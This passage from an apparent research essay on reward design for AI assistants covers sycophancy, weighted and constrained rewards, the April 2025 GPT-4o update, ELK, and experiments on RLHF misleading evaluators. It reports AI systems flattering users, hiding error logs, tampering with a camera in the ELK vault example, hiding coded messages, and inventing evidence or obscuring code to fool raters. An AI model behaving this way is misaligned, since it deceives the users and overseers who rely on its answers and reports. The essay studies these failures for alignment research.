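This ratio is near 1 when the wording is as confident as the evidence warrants, and much larger when the wording overclaims. Used as a reward, it would not encourage a policy to find out more, because it equals 1 even for a vague reply with hardly any support. The Brier score alone similarly fails to encourage correct answers. Adding a reward for correctness would fix this, but only where there is an answer key. If the ratio uses averages over many answers, overconfidence about unsupported claims can also cancel out excessive doubt about well-supported ones. Penalising the squared gap between confidence and support for each answer would prevent that.

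Measuring the support is harder. DeVilling acknowledges that overlap with retrieved documents depends on the quality of the collection, and that counting citations may reward wordy answers. If the retrieved pages repeat the misconception about antibiotics, a confident false answer will score as well supported. If a person or a model judges the evidence instead, the risk of collapse returns.

An assistant can also mislead with true statements that it is justified in making confidently. For example, there is plenty of evidence that many people who take antibiotics for a cold feel better within a week, so an assistant could say this without hedging and score a Φ of almost exactly 1.

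## Weighing several criteria in one reward

Even if developers could score accuracy perfectly, they would still have to decide how much it should count. Training has to rank a correct but curt reply against a kind but vague one using a single number. This requires a rule for how much weight each consideration gets, including how to weigh immediate effects against later ones, and where a limit applies.

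Plato described two quite different ways of measuring pleasure, and proposals for fixing a reward signal tend to resemble one or the other.

### Two measures in Plato

In Plato's *Protagoras* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924), Socrates asks how people can know what is best and still do something else because pleasure has "overcome" them. He first gets agreement that people call the pleasures of food, drink and sex bad only because illness or poverty follows, and call surgery and physical training good only because health follows. That leaves only pleasure and pain to weigh. Someone who chooses wrongly must therefore have misjudged the amounts, much as people misjudge size because nearby objects look larger than distant ones. An art of measurement would correct the mistake, so Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance.

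This measure corrects satisfaction without adding another criterion. For the user whose antibiotics upset their stomach for four days, the total becomes 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, so the assistant should not have agreed. The measure does not penalise the falsehood itself. It also counts later pain as much as immediate pain, which amounts to a discount factor of 1.

In Plato's *Philebus* (Harold North Fowler's translation, 1925), Socrates describes a man who enjoys picturing gold coming to him, although no gold will come. The pleasure is real, but Socrates calls it false because it rests on something that will not happen. He adds that pleasures can also look larger than they are because of their distance or because they are seen beside a pain.

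Plato's Socrates then puts together a good life as if he were mixing a drink. He lets in every kind of knowledge, along with the true pleasures and those that go with health and self-restraint, but keeps out the most intense pleasures because they disrupt thinking. He also adds truth, and warns that a mixture without measure and proportion ruins its ingredients. In his final ranking, measure comes first, followed by proportion, wisdom, true opinion and, in fifth place, pure pleasures.

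Shaw argues in *Plato on Pleasure and Pain* that the function of pleasure in the *Philebus* is to track a return to health and harmony. People mistake it for the point of life, much as students mistake a good grade for the point of a course when the grade only tracks what they have learned. This explains why pleasure is worth having and why it is dangerous, since it can track the good inaccurately.

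Shaw also describes an error that a later rating may not correct. A hungry person may enjoy a meal as much as they expected and still overrate it, because hunger made the pleasure seem greater. Similarly, a user who has worried about an illness all week may rate a reassuring reply highly because it contrasts with the worry. Asking the user again two weeks later would correct a wrong prediction about the illness, but they might still remember the relief as being as valuable as it felt at the time.

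A thumbs-up can be a completely sincere report of pleasure and still be a poor guide to whether the answer met the user's needs. This holds even if, as the obvious objection goes, nobody can be wrong about their own pleasure. In the dialogue, Protarchus at first says that when a pleasure comes with a false opinion, only the opinion is false, but he gives way after Socrates describes the man with the gold. According to van Zoonen (2025), in *Deceptive Pleasure in Plato's Republic*, many modern scholars still raise this objection against a related argument in the *Republic*. He replies that Plato takes pleasure to be more than a feeling, because it also requires that some need is actually being met.

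The two dialogues correspond to two ways of repairing a reward. A developer who follows the *Protagoras* keeps satisfaction as the target and estimates it better, for example by asking users later. One who follows the *Philebus* adds a standard that can't be derived from satisfaction. The difference matters most when a false belief never does any harm. If an assistant falsely tells a user that a late colleague had admired their work, and the user is happy about it for the rest of their life, a reward based on a perfect measurement of lifelong pleasure would be high for that answer.

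### Reward as evidence

A recent proposal falls between these two positions. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward is both the signal a system learns from and the quantity it tries to maximise. In a May 2026 talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argued that these are separate in humans and other animals. On his account, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to increase. He compares this with vision, in which light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is, but is not what the perception is about.

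His example is someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less. The person's estimate of its value has changed without any new experience of its taste. The account also explains why people usually see something wrong with pressing a button that produces only pleasure. The pleasure would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that people can discount once they know how it works.

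De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary learning methods find the right values if the reward signal equals basic value on average, however noisy it is. They fail if the signal is systematically misleading, for example when the true goal is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

Raters' preference for agreement is a systematic error. Suppose each rating equals the real benefit of a reply, plus 0.5 points if the reply agrees with the user, plus random noise of about 1 point. Averaging 10,000 ratings reduces the noise to about 0.01 points but doesn't reduce the 0.5 points added for agreement, so more data only makes the developer more certain of a wrong estimate. To correct the error, the developer must know from a source other than the ratings that agreement inflates them.

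This account of how reward could be evidence has two limits when applied to training an assistant. First, standard RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely without the policy interpreting its score as evidence of anything, so developers would have to do the interpreting or design a different kind of learner. Second, De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether basic value corresponds to anything in the world. He imagines a man, Kurt, who spends his life pursuing holiness, and says that the theory explains Kurt's psychology even if holiness does not exist. A criterion of truth would therefore have to come from outside the theory.

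### Weighted sums

The usual way to put several criteria into one reward is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. With satisfaction and accuracy both scored from 0 to 10, and w as the weight on accuracy, this gives

reward = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × satisfaction

The table gives made-up scores for three replies to the user with the cold.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Accuracy | Reward at w = 0.5 | Reward at w = 0.4 |
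|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics do nothing for a cold." | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| "They seldom do much for a cold, but it's up to you." | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| "Good plan, they will clear it up by the weekend." | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

With equal weights, the correction gets the highest reward. Lowering the weight on accuracy, w, from 0.5 to 0.4 gives the flattering reply the highest reward, although its accuracy score is still zero. The flattery scores 8 points more than the correction on satisfaction and 10 less on accuracy, so it gets the higher reward when 8(1 − w) > 10w, or when w is below about 0.44. The accuracy score in this example tracks truth perfectly, but it fails to protect the user because adding the scores lets higher satisfaction make up for a falsehood.

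The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If the developer rescored satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 20 and left w at 0.5, the flattery would earn 10 and the correction 7. A change in how raters use their scale could have the same effect, even if the weights stayed the same.

The hedged reply in the middle row never earns the highest reward, whatever the weight. It comes closest when the other two tie at 5.56 and it earns 5.44. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe this as a known limitation of weighted sums, which can miss some of the best available compromises. The hedged reply may or may not be a good compromise, but a developer who wanted it could not get it by adjusting w.

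### Limits and strict priorities

A developer can instead set a minimum for accuracy and maximise satisfaction subject to it. With a minimum of 5 for every reply, the policy would choose the hedged reply, which no weighted sum would select. With a minimum of 8, it would have to give the correction, or find a kinder reply that is just as accurate.

The drawback of a minimum is that accuracy above it earns no reward. If two replies both meet the minimum, one that scores 6 for accuracy beats one that scores 10 if people like it slightly more, so strong optimisation will sacrifice any accuracy above the minimum for approval. Errors in measuring accuracy matter most near the minimum, because the policy gains by finding replies that the scorer wrongly places just above it.

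If the minimum applies to the average over many replies, the result can be worse. Suppose the average accuracy must be at least 8. One policy could give the correction half the time and the hedged reply the other half, for an average satisfaction of 3.5. Another could give the correction to four users in five and flatter the fifth, for the same average accuracy and an average satisfaction of 3.6. The second policy scores higher, even though it tells one user in five something completely false.

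Averages also hide this kind of concentration in practice. Anthropic's figures for sycophancy in personal guidance would meet an overall limit of 10%, even though the rate in conversations about relationships was 25%. The agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues has a similar weakness when a developer applies the same penalty to all prompts.

A stricter option is to rank replies by accuracy first and use satisfaction only to break ties. Greater satisfaction then can't make up for lower accuracy, but a reply scoring 9.99 for accuracy ranks below one scoring 10, even if it is far kinder and the difference is a trivial detail. If the accuracy scores contain any noise, exact ties almost never happen, so satisfaction has almost no influence.

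A developer can approximate a strict priority for accuracy over satisfaction by giving accuracy a large weight. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, counting each point of accuracy 11 times ensures that no gain in satisfaction makes up for losing one. The two approaches differ when the outcome is uncertain. A 1% chance of losing a point of accuracy lowers the expected reward by only 0.11, so the weighted policy will accept that risk for a small gain in satisfaction. Under a strict priority, the policy would refuse the risk however large the gain. For most questions about colds, the large weight seems preferable, because people routinely accept small risks of minor errors and an assistant that never did could say very little.

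### Whether one number can be enough

The choice between these rules is part of a broader dispute. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising a single numerical reward can produce intelligence and its abilities. They said this number could represent a weighted combination of objectives.

Vamplew and colleagues replied that an agent with several aims should receive several rewards, in a list called a vector. They argue that weighted sums miss some compromises, and that no single number can in general represent a strict priority of one aim over another. They add that a single reward is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors are more general.

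The argument about missed compromises is a stronger objection to weighted sums than to single numbers in general. Multiplying satisfaction by accuracy also produces one number, but the hedged reply then scores highest, with 30 against 20 for the correction and 0 for the flattery. A developer can use a reward like this in standard RLHF, where an episode is a single answer.

Combining criteria is harder in longer episodes, because reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from each step. Suppose an assistant's first reply scores 10 for satisfaction and 0 for accuracy, and its second scores 0 and 10. Multiplying the two scores for each reply gives 0 both times, so the total reward is 0. If the developer wanted to multiply the totals for the whole conversation, the reward should be 10 × 10 = 100. A vector reward keeps the satisfaction and accuracy totals separate until the end, when the developer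 can combine them in any way.

Vamplew and colleagues also make a more practical argument that doesn't depend on what a single number can express. If a system learns about each aim separately, its developers can change the priorities later without starting again, and when something goes wrong they can see which aim was traded for which. They also worry about systems that pursue one simple reward without limit. *Reward is Enough* describes an agent that gets a point for each round pebble it collects and eventually builds a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues find this uncomfortably close to the well-known thought experiment in which a machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

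They concede that a single reward is probably enough for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge. Evolution, which selects only for reproduction, has also produced animals with many separate drives. They answer that deliberately building in several aims is easier than waiting for them to emerge. However, a system with a vector of rewards, one for each aim, still needs a measure for comparing replies, because it has to choose one.

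### The formal conditions

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. It proves that a reward based only on the latest step, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express those preferences if and only if five conditions hold.

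| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are ranked or tied | Comfort and candour are incomparable |
| Transitivity | No cycles of preference | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects equally with a third leaves their order unchanged | Average accuracy must be at least 8 |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | Accuracy has strict priority |
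| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures only scales the difference between them, by a factor from 0 to 1 | Both sides of a quarrel must get the same verdict |

Completeness allows a goal to treat two replies as equally good, but a tie is different from being unable to compare them. If a comforting reply and a candid one are tied, any small improvement to the comforting one, such as a better closing sentence, should make it the better reply. Someone who thinks that comfort and candour can't be compared may still have no preference after the improvement, and a single reward cannot represent that attitude. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that treating a goal as a reward rules out values that are incomparable or have no common scale, and urges designers to be aware of this restriction.

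Setting a minimum for the average breaks independence, as the replies about antibiotics show. Flattering 20% of users and correcting the rest meets the minimum of 8, while flattering 30% gives an average of 7 and fails, so the first policy is better. Now suppose each policy applies to only half the users and the other half all get the correction. The overall rates of flattery fall to 10% and 15%, so both policies meet the minimum, and the second is now better because it has higher satisfaction. The order has reversed even though the added half was the same in both cases. Bowling and colleagues use a similarly structured example to show that goals with constraints on averages can fall outside the hypothesis.

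This is a limitation of single rewards, but it is also a reason to doubt the average minimum. Under that rule, whether an assistant may deceive one user depends on how honest it has been with others. A developer who finds this unacceptable has a reason to set a minimum for each reply instead, even if a single reward could express an average one.

Giving accuracy strict priority over satisfaction violates continuity, which requires some gamble between the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. The correction is the most accurate reply, the hedged reply is in the middle and the flattery is the least accurate. A gamble with a 60% chance of the correction and a 40% chance of the flattery has an average accuracy of 6, the same as the hedged reply, but ranks higher because its average satisfaction is 5.2 against 5. With any smaller chance of the correction, the gamble ranks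 lower because it is less accurate on average. No gamble between the correction and the flattery is therefore exactly as good as the hedged reply.

The last condition matters for consistency. Suppose Anna and Ben ask an assistant, in separate conversations, which of them was in the wrong. The case is unclear, and the developer will accept either verdict as long as both hear the same one. No reward that scores the two replies separately can express this. The two consistent pairs of replies use the same four scores as the two inconsistent pairs, so their totals must be equal. If both consistent pairs earn the maximum, both inconsistent pairs must earn it too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that some tasks have no suitable reward of this step-by-step kind, and gives efficient methods for checking whether a given task has one. Scoring the two replies together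 solves the problem here, because the reward can then depend on both.

These results leave developers a good deal of freedom, because a single number can express many goals that a weighted sum cannot and can approximate most of the others. In practice, the more common danger is that developers add several signals together without anyone knowing how much of one the system will give up to gain more of another.

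### The GPT‑4o update

The sycophantic update to GPT‑4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of this. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had reason to want this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

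Each of the changes had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company has not published the weights, but the arithmetic of RLHF shows how this could happen. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user with the cold 20% of the time, the penalty β is 0.2, and the primary signal favours the correction by 0.5 points. After training, the policy agrees 2% of the time. Adding a signal that shifts the reward 0.4 points towards agreement raises this to 13%. A second change of the same size would have the same effect on its own, but the two together raise agreement to 53%. Someone who tested the changes one at a time might have considered either one tolerable.

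OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. Its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their responses with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users.

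The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared. They used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that it had the right goal. The testers' unease was less precise, but it didn't depend on those measures.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company knew the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

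In that first account, the company promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, change training to steer the model away from sycophancy, and give users more control over the assistant's personality. Rewarding long-term satisfaction is a fix in the spirit of the *Protagoras*, since it measures the same quantity over a longer period. Letting users choose a personality may suit people who want bluntness, but it could also let someone choose to hear only agreement.

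In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to include sycophancy tests in the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and invite some users to try certain models early. The blocking rule is closer to a limit, because a model's popularity cannot make up for failing it. But the rule applies only after training, and it depends on someone noticing the fault.

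This is one company's account of its own mistake, and OpenAI called it an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs-up signal, so how much the signal contributed is uncertain. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Separate scores for correctness and preference

A developer can at least measure truth separately before combining it with other criteria. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a reward model that evaluates an answer one sentence at a time. For each sentence, the model first checks whether it matches the supporting documents, then reasons about whether it is correct.

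An answer can stay close to its sources and still be wrong. In one of their examples, a document gives 1949 as the year *1984* was published, and an answer gives 1949 as the year it was written. Orwell wrote the book in 1948, but a reward for matching the sources would not penalise the error.

The training data came from 2,133 questions put to a search engine run by the Chinese company Tencent. One group of annotators marked whether each sentence in the answers matched the documents. Others then used web searches and reference works to judge whether the sentence was correct. The annotators marked about 87% of the sentences as correct, which makes it hard for a model to learn to spot errors. Training the reward model further with a reward only for correct judgments made it worse at finding errors. It improved only when the researchers added an extra reward for catching a mistake and an extra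 penalty for missing one.

Even the best version found errors only moderately well. Its F1 score for incorrect sentences, which combines the share of errors it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.34 out of 1. Flagging every sentence as incorrect would have scored about 0.22.

Ma and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter language model using either this correctness score, a separate preference score for usefulness, or both. They tested it on 94 difficult search questions and on 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese-language collection.

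| Reward used in training | Search questions: fully correct answers | Search questions: correct sentences | CRUD: fully correct answers | CRUD: correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 94 | 88.8% | 66 of 100 | 90.8% |
| Preference only | 53 of 94 | 86.7% | 76 of 100 | 91.8% |
| Correctness only | 50 of 94 | 88.8% | 84 of 100 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 of 94 | 91.6% | 86 of 100 | 94.9% |

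Using both rewards gave the best results on every measure. It also produced the most useful answers, with 43 wins and 20 losses against the untrained model on the search questions, compared with 34 wins and 28 losses for preference alone. Truth and preference did not conflict here, probably in part because the preference score came from comparing each answer with one the correctness model had already marked as perfect. These were also ordinary requests for information, and few people asking them would have been hoping for a particular answer, as the user with the cold was.

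The evidence is fairly weak. Six more correct answers out of 94 could easily be chance, and another language model, GPT‑4.1, was the final judge of both correctness and usefulness. On the search questions, the researchers helped GPT‑4.1 by pointing out known mistakes.

More importantly, the two scores are still added together, with each sentence receiving its own correctness score plus a multiple of the preference score for the whole answer. A false sentence in a well-liked answer therefore scores higher than it would in a disliked one, and with a large enough multiple, the preference score would outweigh the penalty for being false. Keeping the scores separate until they are added lets a developer see this trade-off but does not prevent it.

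### A separate report rewarded for honesty

OpenAI's work on "confessions", from December 2025, avoids adding the criteria together by rewarding two pieces of text separately. The model answers as usual, then writes a report on whether its answer did what it was supposed to do. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report changes the reward for the answer.

Rewarding the answer and honesty about it separately removes a reason to conceal faults. Suppose a confident bluff earns 10 points as an answer, and admitting the bluff would reduce that to zero. In a combined reward, honesty would have to earn more than 10 points for an admission to raise the total. With separate rewards, the admission doesn't lower the answer's score, however high it is.

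For the same reason, the confession does not discourage the bluff. If the reward for the answer favours agreement, the assistant may still tell the user with the cold that antibiotics are a good plan, then admit in its report that they are not. The admission helps only if the user sees it or a developer acts on it. The method also moves the problem of measuring truth from the answer to the report, because someone or something must judge whether the confession is honest.

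## When the judge of truth can only judge appearances

When developers have no answer key, someone has to judge which answers are true. According to the argument for collapse, training then favours whatever the judge accepts, true or not. If the argument always held, adding a criterion of truth to a reward would only change whose approval the policy is trained to get.

It holds when the judge's mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can act on. Consider three checkers who each judge 80% of answers correctly. The first makes mistakes at random. The second makes mistakes only on the fifth of questions where a false answer sounds more reassuring than the true one, and always accepts the false answer to those questions. The third gets everything wrong on Fridays and everything right on the other four working days. The table shows the average reward each would give on a question with a reassuring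 false answer, if acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0.

| Checker | True answer | Reassuring false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slips at random | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Prefers reassurance | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong on Fridays | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Of the three checkers, only the one who prefers reassurance trains the policy to give false answers. Random errors shrink the difference in average reward between true and false answers, but true answers still earn more. A policy that can't tell what day the checker is working can't exploit the Friday pattern. A developer who knew only that all three checkers were 80% accurate could not tell which one to avoid.

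Human ratings vary widely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Some of this variation may reflect lasting differences between people. Random variation does less harm than raters' preference for replies that agree with them. A policy can act on that preference because the prompt usually shows what the user believes.

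### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful judge who doesn't favour flattery can make systematic mistakes. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for raters who see less than the system they are rating. In their example, an assistant installs software by running commands on a user's computer. When a command fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or redirect it so that the user never sees it. The user compares the logs of different attempts and picks the better one.

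G is the true value of what happened in an attempt, but the user rates the attempt by the value they would expect given its log. Lang and colleagues call this expected value G_obs and prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant. The policy that maximises the learned reward is then the one whose work looks best to the user.

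Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, an untouched computer 0 and a failed installation −1. If the user sees an error message, they know the installation failed, so G and G_obs are both −1. Without a message, the user might think it 60% likely that the assistant did nothing and 40% likely that it hid a failure, which gives a G_obs of −0.4. Hiding the message therefore raises G_obs by 0.6, even though the installation still failed and the user suspects the assistant may have hidden it.

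Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the user overestimates the results by more than they would under the truly best policy. In a second failure, overjustification, the policy does worse at the task to stop the user from underestimating its work. An assistant might fill the log with unnecessary detail to prove that a quiet installation succeeded. Whenever the policy that RLHF favours is worse than the truly best one, it must show at least one of these failures.

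The problem would disappear if the user reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved. Someone who knows that it hides every error will treat a missing error message as a possible failure and rate it accordingly. Since real raters don't know this, Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters believe when they see a given log, and using that model to correct the learned reward. This improved performance in small experiments. But developers would have to know those beliefs, and Lang and colleagues prove that even then the ratings are sometimes not enough to determine the true values.

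The simulated shop in Liang and colleagues' study of bullshit is another case of partial observation, since only the chatbot could see the product table. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, and empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims became more common.

### The guarded diamond

A rater who can't see what happened could still give accurate feedback if the system reported it honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines how developers could train a system to do this.

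"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's security devices, and people watch the room through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the current footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of the room in front of the camera, and the footage would still look perfect.

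To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads this computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and they hope it will also answer truthfully when people are unsure.

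Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains a diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the planned actions, and gives that as its answer.

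| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays, camera works | Safe | "Safe", scores 1 | "Safe", scores 1 |
| Clumsy thief in full view | Stolen | "Stolen", scores 1 | "Stolen", scores 1 |
| Perfectly hidden theft, left out of training | None | "Stolen", no score | "Safe", no score |
| Perfectly hidden theft, labelled by mistake | Safe | "Stolen", scores 0 | "Safe", scores 1 |

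When people label correctly, the two reporters earn the same score, so the data can't favour the direct translator. A mistaken label favours the human simulator, which makes the same mistake. In the case of the hidden theft, they also differ on the test borrowed from Nozick. The footage would look the same if the diamond were safe, so the human simulator would give the same answer with or without the theft.

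Likewise, a chat assistant that reports the medical facts and one that reports what its raters believe would give different answers only where the raters are mistaken or unsure.

Better labels may only lead the reporter to simulate a better judge. Someone could plan a theft to fool the other viewers and then label the footage with what really happened. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick people could invent. AI assistants could teach the viewers about tricks they don't yet understand, but teaching them everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Some tricks could therefore still fool the best-informed viewer.

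### Penalties on the reporter

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty on how a reporter works out its answers that would make training produce the direct translator, even though both reporters fit the data. They treat the search as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker tries to describe a possible world where it fails.

One proposal is to penalise complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the whole scene, whereas a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. The breaker replies that the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the dictionary grows with the predictor. Suppose the human simulator takes 100 pages to describe. A direct translator might take 20 pages for a simple predictor but 500 for one that represents the room as atoms, and the penalty would then favour the human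 simulator.

The report works this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people recognise only larger objects that move or flicker. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules people use to predict how the objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating people is simpler than translating directly.

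A penalty on computation time looks more promising. A human simulator has to reason from the footage to a conclusion, while a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But on the training questions, this reasoning may take less time than finding the answer in a predictor with ten trillion variables. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to make the direct translator faster, and left this open for further research.

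They also consider penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation, since a theft happens before the footage that hides it. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can predict that people will see nothing wrong before it has computed whether the theft will succeed. A reporter under pressure to answer early could answer "safe" on that basis.

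Another proposal is to penalise inconsistency. Suppose a screen hides the empty pedestal in two nearly identical thefts, but later tears in one of them. A human simulator would report only the theft with the torn screen, and this inconsistency might expose it. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to produce whatever set of answers passes the consistency checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues admit that this counterargument is far from watertight, and think some consistency check may still give direct translation a large advantage.

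In the counterexamples on complexity, computation and consistency, the difficulty of satisfying people depends mainly on the people, while translating accurately gets harder as the system grows. The argument for collapse is therefore weakest for systems that represent the world much as people do, and gets stronger as their representations differ more from people's.

### The prizes and later work

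In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited others to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The prize-winning proposals overcame the counterexamples listed up to that point, but the centre then described further counterexamples to their approaches.

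One group of proposals came close to turning Nozick's test into a reward. Because the footage is the same whether the diamond is safe or secretly stolen, these proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage, so its answers would vary without tracking the facts. A tester with known pairs of true and false claims can avoid this problem by checking that the reward moves in the right direction, but here nobody knows which direction is right.

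Other proposals rewarded a reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's state. But the reporter could help by hiding a code in its wording. If the developers allowed only "yes" and "no", it could hide the code in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as questions about the far side of the moon.

Some entrants suggested requiring answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports each theft until the screen becomes too fast to see, then abruptly switches to "safe", while the direct translator keeps reporting the theft. But measuring smoothness requires deciding which situations are close together, and the predictor's internal states may be a poor guide to that. For example, if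 the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

Another idea was to train on the judgments of increasingly careful people and extrapolate to a perfect judge. Harris, Corra and colleagues tried a small version of this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). Their model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, while agreeing earned s points, where s represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and each prompt had a label describing the evaluator. The researchers then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

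The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The method worked in six of nine training runs. The task was also easier than the one the prize entrants faced, because correcting the user earned a higher reward than agreeing whenever s was below 1. The training data therefore already included evaluators who favoured the truth, and the label identified them to the model. The experiment supports labelling feedback by its quality, but doesn't cover a mistake that every available judge makes.

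The Alignment Research Center anticipated this difficulty. A model trained on labelled judges may learn to simulate whichever judge the label describes, and nobody knows how it will respond to a label that no real judge has had.

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Lang and colleagues still described it as unsolved in 2024, and Harris and colleagues present their method as only a small step towards solving it.

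### Experiments with misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether collapse happens with real people. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

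The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people rely on a few simple tests. The table compares evaluations before and after RLHF.

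| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small flaws in a reward can abruptly change a policy, reports a 1.8-point drop for the general reward model. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

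The evaluators weren't simply careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

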